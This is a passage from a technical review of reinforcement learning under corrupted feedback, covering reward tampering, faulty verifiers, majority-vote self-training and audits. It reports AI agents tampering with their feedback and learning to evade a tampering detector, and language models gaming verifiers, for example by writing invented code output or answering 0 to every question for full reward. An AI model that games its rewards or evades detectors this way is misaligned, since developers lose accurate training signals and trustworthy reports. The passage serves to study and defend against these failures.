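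Suppose the supervisor gives cleaning a 1 and pressing the button a 0, and the agent currently chooses each half the time:

| Query | Rating received if the agent cleans | Rating received if it presses the button | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| Press the button | 0 | 10 | 5 |

An ordinary learner would compare 1 for cleaning with 10 for pressing. The decoupled learner compares 6 for cleaning with 5 for pressing, and that gap of 1 is the supervisor's true difference. The button raises both averages equally, so it doesn't make pressing look better than cleaning.

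The proof for policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy's parameters directly, takes only a line. Write d(k) for the true rating of query k, c for the amount that tampering adds, and g(k) for the change in the parameters that makes k more likely. The average update is

E[(d(k) + c) · g(k)] = E[d(k) · g(k)] + E[c] · E[g(k)]

The last term splits into a product because the query is independent of the action that caused c. The average of g(k) is zero, since the probabilities of all actions always add up to one. The last term is therefore zero, which leaves the update that an agent with untouched ratings would make.

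Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated three-dimensional world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks stores the feedback, so the agent can falsify it by pushing them.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
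| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Learner with feedback that it can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from approval itself. An agent that looks only one step ahead has no reason to go out of its way to reach the blocks, though it still threw them when it passed by. Decoupling cut the remaining tampering roughly in half for Q-learning and by two thirds for policy gradients. The detector had caught every case of tampering by an agent it hadn't seen before. But the agent that trained against the detector learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

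The guarantee depends on two assumptions. The first is that the supervisor's ratings are accurate, including for actions that nobody carries out. In the experiments, the ratings came from a network that had learned from the true rewards, which is a much better supervisor than most people could be. The second is that tampering adds the same amount to the rating of every query. Uesato and colleagues call this too strong for many real settings because an action may inflate only its own rating, as a robot might by persuading its supervisor that persuasion is good.

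Suppose pressing the button adds 10 to the feedback only when the queried action is also pressing it. An agent that presses with probability p then receives average feedback of 10p for pressing and 1 for cleaning. It still learns to clean if p is below 0.1, but learns to press if p is above that. This fits a conjecture by Uesato and colleagues that the method may tolerate such actions as long as the agent rarely chooses them.

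The shower also breaks the second assumption, because a wet sensor replaces every rating with a 1. But decoupling still helps a robot in the hallway if it sometimes goes somewhere other than the shower. When it goes into the shower, baking and showering both get a 1. When it goes to the kitchen, the dry sensor passes on the true ratings, and baking gets a higher rating than showering.

### Where the bound comes from

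The obvious objection is that these methods only move the problem. An agent no longer has to know which feedback is false, but it has to know how much is false, how often, or in what way. A wrong limit on the corruption can be as harmful as a wrong reliability estimate. A quantilising agent built for 1% of corrupt states uses a reward threshold of 0.9. If 4% are corrupt, the bound on its regret rises from 0.19 to 0.46. If 10% are corrupt, every state it chooses from could be corrupt, and the bound no longer guarantees anything.

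The layered method of Lykouris and colleagues seems to escape the objection because it works for any amount of corruption C, but it assumes an adversary who has to alter the rewards before the agent draws its arm. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) studies a stronger attacker, who sees which arm the agent has drawn and then changes the reward. Random choices no longer help against this attacker, who can wait to see the result. They also wouldn't protect a quantilising robot if someone could tamper with the sensor after seeing where the robot had settled.

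Against this attacker, knowing the budget makes a large difference. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret bounds are

√(KT) + KC if the agent knows C, and √(KT) + KC² if it does not.

With ten arms, a million rounds and a budget of 100, the two regret bounds are about 4,200 and 103,000. With a budget of 1,000, the first is about 13,000, while the second exceeds the number of rounds and therefore guarantees nothing. Wang and colleagues prove that the squared dependence on the budget is unavoidable for any method whose regret without an attack grows like √T and whose bound adds a separate term for the attack.

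A small amount of corruption can fool an efficient learner. If the learner's regret without an attack is R, it tries clearly inferior arms only about R times. An attacker can make the best arm look inferior by lowering its reward each time the agent pulls it. The agent soon gives up on that arm, so the attacker needs only about R units of corruption to make the agent lose reward in nearly every round. An agent that knows how much corruption the attacker can apply can protect itself by testing the arms for longer, but the extra tests reduce its reward even if no attack comes.

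The other methods are less useful when the limit on corruption is unknown. Maity and Mitra's Q-learning method accepts any upper limit on the corruption rate, but a looser limit gives a weaker guarantee, and they leave a version that needs no limit to future work. Ni and Lai give their agent the corruption budget. Everitt and colleagues list as an open problem how to build a quantilising agent that adjusts its own threshold.

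An agent can't work out the limit from its rewards either, since the original house has one corrupt room and the mirror house has two. If the designers tell the robot that at most one room is corrupt, it can rule out the mirror house, but it still can't tell whether the shower reading is correct.

The designers at least have to supply much less than a reliability estimate for every state. If they check 300 randomly chosen states and find no false reading, they can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the states are corrupt, which is enough to set the threshold of a quantilising agent. They have to draw the sample from all the states the agent could reach, because a sample of the places it visited early in training could easily miss corrupt states such as the shower.

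## Do real feedback errors fit the assumptions?

A few errors in a verifier may do almost no harm if they are random, but the same number can ruin a training run if they all lie where the learner will go, as in the shower example. Each method in the earlier sections assumes a particular kind of error, so its usefulness depends on whether the errors in real feedback are of that kind.

*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of programs that judge robots' behaviour, notes that the harm from scoring errors also depends on how developers use the score. If they use it to choose among recorded demonstrations, the errors average out, because whoever made the recordings had no access to the score. If they use it as a reward, training becomes a search for inputs where the score is wrong, and one rare region of wrong scores can make the reward unusable.

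The best evidence comes from language models that learn from verifiers, because researchers can choose problems whose answers they know, show the model only the verifier's verdicts, and check afterwards which verdicts were false.

### Random errors and the sign of J

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors do to a model trained with GRPO. They write p for the share of the model's answers to a question that are wrong. Their analysis is *mean-field*, meaning that it follows the average update and ignores the luck of which answers the model happens to sample. Right answers then score higher than wrong ones by J/σ on average, where σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. In the simplest case, with one right and one wrong way to answer, p changes at the rate

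dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. Everything after the minus sign is positive except possibly J, so J alone sets the direction. If J is above 0, wrong answers die out. If it is 0, the model drifts without improving, and if it is below 0, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues call this sudden change at zero a *phase transition*. As long as J is positive, noise affects the speed of learning but not where it ends. With a J of 0.5, for example, training takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier.

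They tested the prediction on Python programming problems with the model Qwen2.5-3B, which solved 12.8% of the test problems before training. A program flipped the verdicts at fixed rates, and each setting had five runs:

| J | FP | FN | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
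| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

In the two rows with a J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives, and the formula may explain why. Suppose 87% of the answers to a question are wrong. The verifier with an FP of 0.7 accepts 74% of all answers, which makes σ 0.44. The verifier with an FN of 0.7 accepts only 4%, which makes σ 0.19, so the model learns more than twice as fast with it. By the same formula, false negatives become more harmful than false positives once most answers are right.

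The program flipped each verdict independently, so the errors were guaranteed to fit the theory. The runs also stopped after 1,410 steps, which is too early to show that noisy training eventually catches up with clean training.

Some models tolerate less noise than the theory allows. Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies of verifier errors describes an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards on a share of the questions. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30% of the questions, where J is still 0.4. Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test with 40% reversed, compared with 75.9% without noise.

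Real verifiers don't have constant error rates either. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers accept 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% in general science. They also cite a language-model verifier that rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A single J for the whole training set would hide these differences.

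### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic errors directly. Their models had to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task where a program can check every answer exactly. The researchers then built particular faults into this perfect verifier. Before training, the two models solved 20.6% and 16.2% of the problems. Afterwards their accuracies were:

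| Fault in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
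| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false negatives did little damage because the models learned to avoid them. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. False positives that the models could trigger did much more damage. With the 10% tolerance, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50, and the models had little to learn from because almost every answer got the same reward.

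The two keywords led to different results because the models wrote different things around them. A model rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and then usually got the sum right. A model rewarded for "python" wrote code and made up the output. At first an ordinary attempt earned a reward about one time in five, while an attempt with invented code always earned one. The observed reward therefore rose as accuracy fell, which Moya and colleagues call the signature of reward hacking.

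The verifier in this experiment accepted every right answer, so FN was 0 and J could not be negative. If 5% of wrong answers contained the keyword at the start of training, J was 0.95 at that point, and the mean-field result would predict fast learning. But that result assumes that every wrong answer to a question has the same chance of being accepted. Here wrong answers with the keyword always passed and the rest never did, and the model could choose which kind to give.

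To predict which triggers cause a collapse, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a trigger t:

C(t) = average of A*(y) over all answers y that contain t

A* is the score an answer would get within its group from a perfect verifier. C(t) is positive if answers with the trigger tend to be better than the model's other answers. The researchers then trained about 60 models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of them show the pattern:

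| Phrase | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

"Reason step by" and "let me verify" were about equally strong signs of a wrong answer, but "reason step by" started out twice as common. The model rewarded for it came to repeat its instructions without ever answering. The other model learned to solve the problems before it had produced "let me verify" often enough for training to reinforce it. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread even when they were rare, because they came with correct work, and accuracy levelled off early. Frequency also explains why the fault that rewarded "python" had no effect on a version of Qwen that had already learned to follow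 instructions. That model never wrote the word, so it was never rewarded for it.

A trigger also has to work reliably for models to exploit it. When "python" produced a false positive only half the time, the models did not exploit it, and training was almost as good as with a perfect verifier. At 80%, Qwen's accuracy began to collapse but started to recover after about 100 steps. Gupta and Joshi attribute the result at 50% to a low conditional advantage. But conditional advantage as defined can't explain it, because A* comes from the perfect verifier and doesn't depend on how often the trigger works. A simpler explanation is that models can get more reward by solving the problems than by using a trigger that works half the time, since they eventually solve about 90% of them. This doesn't explain why they ignored the trigger early on, when they solved only a fifth of the problems, though perhaps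 it was too rare.

A verifier's overall error rate reveals little about how its errors affect training. In another test, the verifier accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, but only if they were too high (or, in a second version, too low). It made fewer errors than a verifier that accepted near misses on both sides, yet the models trained with it did worse, probably because the rewards pushed them steadily in one direction.

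Researchers planted these faults, but *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports the same contrast for verifiers modelled on ones that practitioners build. It uses a task where a program can compute the true reward of every answer. Noise weakened the learning signal, while a verifier that accepted too much lowered the true reward in every repeat of the experiment. Gupta and Joshi list several language models that failed in a similar way when used as judges. In one study, the judge's rewards diverged from the true rewards near step 450, and in another, five of ten training runs collapsed.

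### Leaky tests that did no measurable harm

Some systematic false positives are nearly harmless. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied a fault that nobody had planted. MBPP, a widely used collection of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and some wrong programs pass them all. An extended version has about 105 tests per problem. Zhang trained the same small model on the same 250 problems, with five runs of 400 steps for each set of tests, and preregistered the main predictions and the analysis.

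The model trained on the original tests received 8.37 percentage points more reward. On new problems, scored with the extended tests, it was only 0.20 points worse, and the true gap was below 0.75 points with 95% confidence. False positives made up 14.5% of the rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference that could be due to chance. This share did not grow in an 800-step run or in two other model families either.

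These errors were systematic, since the original tests accept the same wrong program every time, just as the wet sensor reads 1 on every visit. Zhang found that the untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, and that training mostly didn't change how common they were. When a group contained both a wrong program that passed and a right one, both got the same score, so training did not favour the wrong one. Of the groups with at least one accepted program, only 12% to 14% had no correct program among those accepted.

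The contrast with "python" is probably due to how widely each trick works. The keyword earns a reward on every question, so each success makes the model more likely to use it on the next. An incorrect program that happens to pass three tests for one problem is of no use for another. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) tests this idea by keeping the false-positive rate fixed and varying how many questions share the same accepted wrong answer. According to its full title, such sharing can both suppress and amplify reward hacking. The paper also describes a split among researchers over whether a model merely inherits its hacks from earlier training or reinforcement learning amplifies them. Zhang's results fit the first account, and those of Egashira and colleagues fit the second.

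The reassuring result deserves some caution because the models were small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training. The extended tests also have faults. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that these tests rejected and found that only 48% were clearly wrong, so the two verifiers differed less than it appears from the raw numbers.

The study also shows that the errors can be predicted before training starts. Zhang drew 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. This count predicted which problems would later produce false rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the problems it flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others. The count gives a reliability estimate for each problem, but calculating it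 required the extended tests.

### When the answer key contains the model's own mistakes

Errors in an answer key can favor the model being trained. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined an earlier claim that models learn almost as well from wrong answer keys as from right ones. The wrong keys in the earlier work were mistakes made by a language model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of these supposedly wrong answers were correct. Removing them left 12,769 mathematics problems whose keys were all wrong.

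The same model scored 8 to 10 points lower when trained on these keys than when trained on correct ones. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong keys rose, dropping 1.5 points when 10% were wrong and 9.8 points when all were wrong.

J does not predict this result well either. When the key is wrong, the verifier rejects every right answer and accepts one wrong answer, so J is negative for any model that ever gives that wrong answer. The mean-field result predicts collapse, but the trained model did slightly better than the untrained one with one attempt at each new problem. It may have learned something useful from the false rewards, such as how to present an answer. With several attempts, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model.

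Zhu and Kang then made half of the keys wrong and applied the forward correction of Cai and colleagues, using the true noise rates rather than estimates. The correction still gave no consistent improvement over ordinary training. Four other modified training algorithms did no better, and all five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on correct keys.

A small calculation shows what goes wrong. With half of the keys wrong, the average false-negative rate is about 0.5, so the forward correction gives accepted answers a weight of 0.5 and rejected answers −0.5:

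| Answer | Weight if the key is right | Weight if the key is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| The wrong answer listed in the bad key | −0.5 | 0.5 |

On every question with a bad key, training still pushes the model towards the wrong answer. The noise rate is correct on average but wrong for each question, because the false-negative rate on any one question is either 0 or 1. To do better, the learner would have to know which keys are bad.

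The model could not have detected the wrong answer keys from its own progress. It earned 149% more reward with them than with the right ones, because the wrong keys listed answers it already tended to give. It also became certain of its answers sooner with the wrong keys. A learner that trusts feedback when its policy settles, as in the trust-weight method described earlier, would probably have rated the wrong keys as more reliable.

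Human errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions with database queries, and found mistakes in 372 of them. Five models were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones. With the forward correction, the gap was still 5.1 to 16.3 points.

### Error rates that shift as the model improves

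Developers usually measure a verifier's error rates once, on a fixed collection of answers, but a model's mistakes change as it learns. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's answers without an answer key. They measured the *true-negative rate*, the share of wrong answers that a verifier rejects. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B had a rate of 0.68 for answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 0.17 for those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

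The false-positive rate is one minus this number, so it rose from 0.32 to 0.83. If the verifier accepted 95% of right answers in both cases, J would fall from 0.63 to 0.12. A correction based on the first measurement would then be far off, even though the verifier was the same.

Weak models often contradict themselves or make obvious errors, which a verifier can spot without solving the problem. Zhou and colleagues found fewer of these errors in the answers of stronger models. When stronger models were wrong, their solutions tended to follow consistently from an early mistake.

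This test compared two models rather than measuring one model during training. The stronger model comes from the same developer as the verifier, so the two may make some of the same mistakes. But the decline appeared for nearly all the verifiers and in all three subject areas, so a shared developer can't explain most of it.

There is less direct evidence from training. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which the model's reward came from the majority vote of its own answers. The share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within 260 steps, while the observed reward kept rising. In another study, a weak judge graded medical answers against a list of criteria. Among the criteria it newly marked as met, the share that were actually unmet grew from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend. Gupta and Joshi regard the shift as a hypothesis for verifiers that compare answers with a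 key.

### An agent that disturbs its own feedback

The agent's own actions can also move errors. *The Fly That Stopped* (Moutesidis, 2026) describes a program that searches websites for security flaws on its own. When the program sends too many requests, its rate limiter holds them back and returns an artificial "service unavailable" message. This message looks the same as a website failure to the part of the program that calculates rewards, so a version that learns from rewards is trained to avoid the pages that its own limiter was protecting.

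These errors depend on the agent's behaviour as well as on the state. A page might give correct feedback to an agent that sends requests slowly and false feedback to one that sends them quickly, so the state in the corrupt reward MDP would have to include how many requests the agent has recently sent. The designers can avoid the problem without estimating which feedback is false, because they know when the limiter is active and can label its messages. Moutesidis does not measure how much the limiter changed what the agent learned, and the records of the final experiments show no such errors.

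A different fault in the same project had a measurable effect. The agent earned a bonus for trying something new, but some tools recorded a blank web address, so every repetition counted as new. Two versions of the agent both ran one failing tool over and over, but one scored +44.4 and the other −8.1, only because the second version's tool recorded its address. Moutesidis had to repeat the comparison of learning methods because the agents had already learned from the false rewards. The scheduler in the final experiments does not learn from rewards.

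### How narrow the evidence is

Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family. Few of the models have more than 32 billion parameters, although Zhu and Kang's largest has 685 billion. Most tasks are mathematical, and several important results come from a single training run or one pairing of model and judge.

The dependence on Qwen matters because some of its models may have been trained on the test problems. When given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a standard test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could fill in the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. In one study, random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on that test by 21.4 points, nearly as much as the 29.1 points from correct rewards. The gain from random rewards largely vanished on a newer test, and other model families gained little or got worse.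 Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations for the gain and consider the question open. Zhu and Kang used the same model, but they also tested it on competition problems published after its release.

The survey found no study that trained agents on long tasks with tools while measuring the errors of their verifiers. The evidence on such tasks comes from audits of the verifiers. In one audit, a program that kept trying variations found wrong solutions that passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. This figure doesn't show how often a model in training would find the same solutions.

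## Can an agent's own estimate be trusted?

The researchers in the last section had the true answers and kept them from the model, so they knew which verdicts were false. An agent that estimates the reliability of its own feedback doesn't have those answers. It can compare its estimate only with its rewards, policy and predictions, and false rewards may have shaped all of them.

Suppose the robot rates the shower sensor at 0.95 and tries to check that number. The readings in the shower are steady, the policy favours the shower, and every visit brings the reward the robot predicted. These observations all fit the estimate, but they all came through the wet sensor and would look the same if the sensor were sound, so they aren't evidence either way.

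### Scoring an estimate with false labels

The usual test of a probability estimate is its *calibration*. If an agent assigns a reliability of 0.9 to many pieces of feedback, about 90% of them should be correct. Checking this requires knowing which ones are correct, and an agent that uses its own feedback to decide can get a perfect score for a bad estimate.

For example, suppose a language model answers 100 questions ten times each, and nine of the ten attempts at each question agree. The model labels the most common answer as correct and gives it a confidence of 0.9. Since 90% of the attempts match these labels, the model looks perfectly calibrated. If the most common answer is wrong on 40 of the questions, a confidence of 0.9 is much too high, but its calibration score stays the same.

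If a share e of the labels is false, the accuracy an agent measures with them differs from the true accuracy by at most e, because only the false labels can cause a difference. A test with 1% false labels therefore measures accuracy to within one percentage point. But the agent would have to know e to use this bound, and e is the kind of number it was trying to estimate. A second model that learned from the same rewards doesn't help much, and even separately trained models share many errors, as the panels of judges showed.

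### A model that marks its own answers

Developers sometimes train language models without an answer key. In *majority-vote training*, the model answers each question several times, and a program uses the most common answer as the correct label. Answers that match the label get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. The size of the majority gives a rough estimate of how reliable the label is, but the label, the reward and the estimate all come from the same model.

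He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what this does to a single question. Let p be the probability that the model gives the most common answer, and let β be the weight of a penalty for moving away from the current policy. The policy that best balances reward and penalty gives that answer with probability

p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

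Each round multiplies the odds of the answer, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β), whether or not the answer is right. With β = 1, an answer that starts with probability 0.40 rises to 0.64, 0.83, 0.93 and 0.97 over four rounds.

In practice, each training step moves p only part of the way to p′. He et al. prove that p still approaches 1 if every step makes real progress and the most common answer stays the same. They tested this on four questions with 1,024 attempts per step. The most common answers made up 7% to 15% of the attempts at the start and more than 98% after 50 steps, and each remained the most common throughout.

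In longer runs on thousands of questions, accuracy rose at first, sometimes above that of a model trained on true answers, and then fell. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) had already reported such a collapse, along with a sudden jump in reward. He et al. tested five kinds of self-generated reward and many settings. Nearly all the runs eventually got worse, and even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

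Wrong labels do little harm at first. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which 92% of the rewards were initially right, even though only 37% of the majority answers were. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem, giving the wrong answer 7 twice and six other wrong answers once each. Because 7 is the most common answer, the two attempts that gave it are wrongly rewarded, but the other six correctly get nothing, so 75% of the rewards are right. If the model later answers 7 in all eight attempts, every attempt is wrongly rewarded.

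As the model's answers to each question converge, the share of correct rewards therefore falls towards the share of correct majority answers, even if no label changes. This may partly explain why, in the run mentioned in the last section, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps while the rewards rose.

In He and colleagues' tests, sampling more answers per question made training less stable. Training collapsed within 180 steps with 32 answers per question and within 220 steps with 16, while runs with eight or fewer stayed stable for a full pass through the data. A larger sample identifies the model's most likely answer more reliably, but it measures only the model's existing tendencies, and it strengthens the push towards that answer.

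*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that was rewarded when its attempts at a question agreed with each other. After 846 training steps on science questions, its final answer to every question was 0. For a question about preparing a sugar solution, it correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams, then answered 0. It received the full reward because all its attempts gave that answer.

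The labels also tend to be least accurate on hard questions, where accurate ones would help the model most. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty. Gupta and Joshi put this share at 26% for MATH-500 and 73% for the harder AIME 2024 competition.

### Why self-marking can still help

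Gupta and Joshi report that majority-vote training also raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 12.9 to 40.2, although the model may have seen some of those problems before.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Training adds up the updates from every question in a batch and applies the total to one shared set of parameters. In batches of 64 or more questions, a question's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore has little effect on the model's output on its own question, and wrong labels matter only if their updates point in a common direction.

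To test this, Wilson and colleagues compared the average update from various rewards with the one from true rewards. A value of 1 means that the two point the same way, and −1 means that they point in opposite directions. (Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1.)

| Reward | Share of rewards that are wrong | Agreement with true rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
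| True rewards, about 20% flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| True rewards, about 20% flipped according to answer length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| True rewards, about 30% flipped according to answer length | 31.4% | −0.129 |

After 20 steps of majority-vote training, the model's majority answer was correct on 13 of 66 hard problems where it had initially been wrong, though none of the 66 were used in the training. The correct majority answers on other questions had improved its reasoning in general, while the wrong ones were mostly specific to one question and so cancelled out like random errors.

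Twenty steps is too short to rule out a later collapse. In He and colleagues' tests, collapse came within 20 steps under some settings and only after hundreds under others. Over the nine steps that Wilson and colleagues followed in detail, errors added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. True rewards also produced a better final model. On MATH-500, the accuracy of the majority answer among 64 rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after training with majority votes and to 84.5% after training with true rewards.

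The stability of self-marking also depends on the number of questions. When He et al. trained a model for 600 steps on sets of different sizes, it remained stable with 32 or 128 questions and collapsed with 512 or more. It even improved on other tests after training on 32 questions chosen so that almost all the initial majority answers were wrong. They suggest that a small set changes the model's behaviour only locally, and they recommend self-marking mainly for adapting a model to a small set of test questions.

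The model's agreement with itself approached 100% in the harmless run with 32 ordinary questions, in the run with 32 wrong majorities, and in the runs that collapsed, so the model could not tell from high agreement which kind of run it was in. *From the Inside Out* (2026) likewise found that agreement rose much faster with majority votes than with true labels, without a matching gain in accuracy. Wilson and colleagues' test separates harmless errors from harmful ones, but it needs the true answers.

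A warning sign that He and colleagues propose also depends on true answers. It is the training step at which the share of correct rewards falls below 1%. Models that took longer to reach it also gained more from ordinary training with true rewards, so it could help developers choose a model. He and colleagues list it as needing no true answers, but they define the accuracy of the rewards as their agreement with rewards based on the true answers, so someone must have those answers to measure it.

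Several groups have tried to make majority votes safer by filtering out uncertain labels or stepping in before a wrong answer takes over. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that the reward still depends on the model's own answers. These methods can slow the collapse, but they treat a mistake that the model makes consistently as a reliable answer.

### Asking the model to check itself

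Some answers are much easier to check than to find. He et al. used one such problem, a puzzle in which a model has to combine given numbers into a sum that reaches a target. The model checked its own solution, and its verdict became the reward. Around training step 200, the model began to exploit its own checking, and the rewards became less accurate. Their accuracy then recovered and stayed above one half, and the true reward kept rising throughout.

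This kind of self-check is less circular than a vote. The puzzle specifies what counts as a solution, and the model learned arithmetic before the rewards began, so it has something to check its answer against. It still has to be good at checking. A version trained to follow instructions improved from above 60% to over 80% with either of two checking instructions, while the untuned version succeeded with only one of them. The robot in the shower has no comparable task description to check against.

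A developer can also ask a model directly whether it cheated. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in 2025 that models would exploit a task's scoring and then, when asked, acknowledge that the user hadn't wanted this. In December 2025, OpenAI described training a model to write a "confession" after its answer, reporting whether it had followed its instructions. The model earned a separate reward for the honesty of this report, so admitting to a hack did not reduce its reward for the answer.

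A model's reports on its own behaviour can contain information that the reward lacks. The model that answered 0 to everything had written out the correct result just before each answer, and honestly reporting this would have exposed the false reward. But rewarding honesty requires a judge who can recognise an honest report, and one who misses a hack will reward the model for denying it. The model can also report only what it has noticed, so its reports would leave out a faulty program that passes its tests by luck.

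### What a random audit can establish

Outside checks break the circle, and a small number can establish a lot. Suppose a person who can recognise the true reward checks n randomly chosen verdicts and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. Setting that to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. This is where the earlier limit of 1% after 300 clean checks comes from. With the same 95% confidence, the limit is 3% after 100 checks and 0.1% after 3,000. The size of the whole collection makes no difference as long as it is much larger than the sample. A single error among 300 checks raises the limit to about 1.6%.

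To test an agent's reliability estimate, the designers should sample the feedback the agent trusts separately from the feedback it distrusts. If the agent distrusts 2% of its feedback, a random sample of 300 from all the feedback will include only about six distrusted ones, far too few to measure how often the distrusted feedback was sound.

The limit applies only to the population that the designers sampled, and training changes that population. Suppose a verifier accepts any answer with a certain keyword, and wrong answers with the keyword make up 0.5% of the model's answers before training. An audit of 300 answers has a 22% chance of including none of these wrong answers (0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22). In that case, the designers would correctly conclude that the error rate is below 1%. If the model then learns to use the keyword in 90% of its answers without solving the problems, the error rate rises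 to 90%.

A weaker guarantee would still hold if the policy changed only a little. If the new policy gives no answer more than k times as often as the old one, the error rate can grow by a factor of k at most, so the limit becomes 3k/n. A cautious update with k = 2 would raise the limit from 1% to 2%. In the keyword example, k is at least 180, so the limit is useless. Reinforcement learning tends to increase the frequency of falsely rewarded answers the most.

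The designers can repeat the audit as the policy changes, but to be 95% confident that ten successive audits all give correct limits of 1%, they need about 530 clean checks in each instead of 300. They also learn nothing about what happens between audits. Gupta and Joshi report that Egashira and colleagues had to replace their faulty verifier with a perfect one only on every tenth step when the fault would otherwise have made accuracy level off early. To prevent a collapse, they had to replace it on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the keyword.

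### Choosing which labels to buy

True labels may help more if designers don't choose at random which problems get them. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with majority votes as labels, but used true labels for 20% of the problems.

They measure a label's value by how much it would change the scores that the training algorithm gives to the model's attempts. Suppose a wrong answer wins five of eight votes. If two of the other attempts are right, the distance between the scores based on the vote and those based on the true label is about 5.3. If none are right, the distance is only 2.8, because the true reward would be 0 for every attempt and the model would have nothing to learn from the question.

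Nobody can calculate this before buying the label, so Wang and colleagues built a method called CARE that predicts it. One small network estimates the probability that the majority answer is right, using the model's internal activations, the lengths of the attempts and the spread of the votes. CARE keeps the majority answers with the highest estimates and reduces their influence in proportion to the remaining doubt. Among the other problems, a second network predicts where a true label would make the most difference. CARE buys those labels and discards the rest of the problems. Average scores on six mathematics tests were:

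| Labels used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels for every problem | 26.69 | 41.14 | 44.59 |
| Majority answers for every problem | 23.18 | 32.03 | 36.52 |
| True labels for a random 20%, majority answers for the rest | 22.86 | 32.15 | 35.46 |
| True labels for the most valuable 20%, majority answers for the rest | 22.76 | 34.95 | 39.51 |
| CARE | 25.67 | 37.07 | 43.59 |

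Training with randomly chosen labels still collapsed, and scores were about the same as with no true labels. CARE prevented the collapse and recovered most of the difference for the smallest and largest models, but less than 60% of it for Qwen3-4B.

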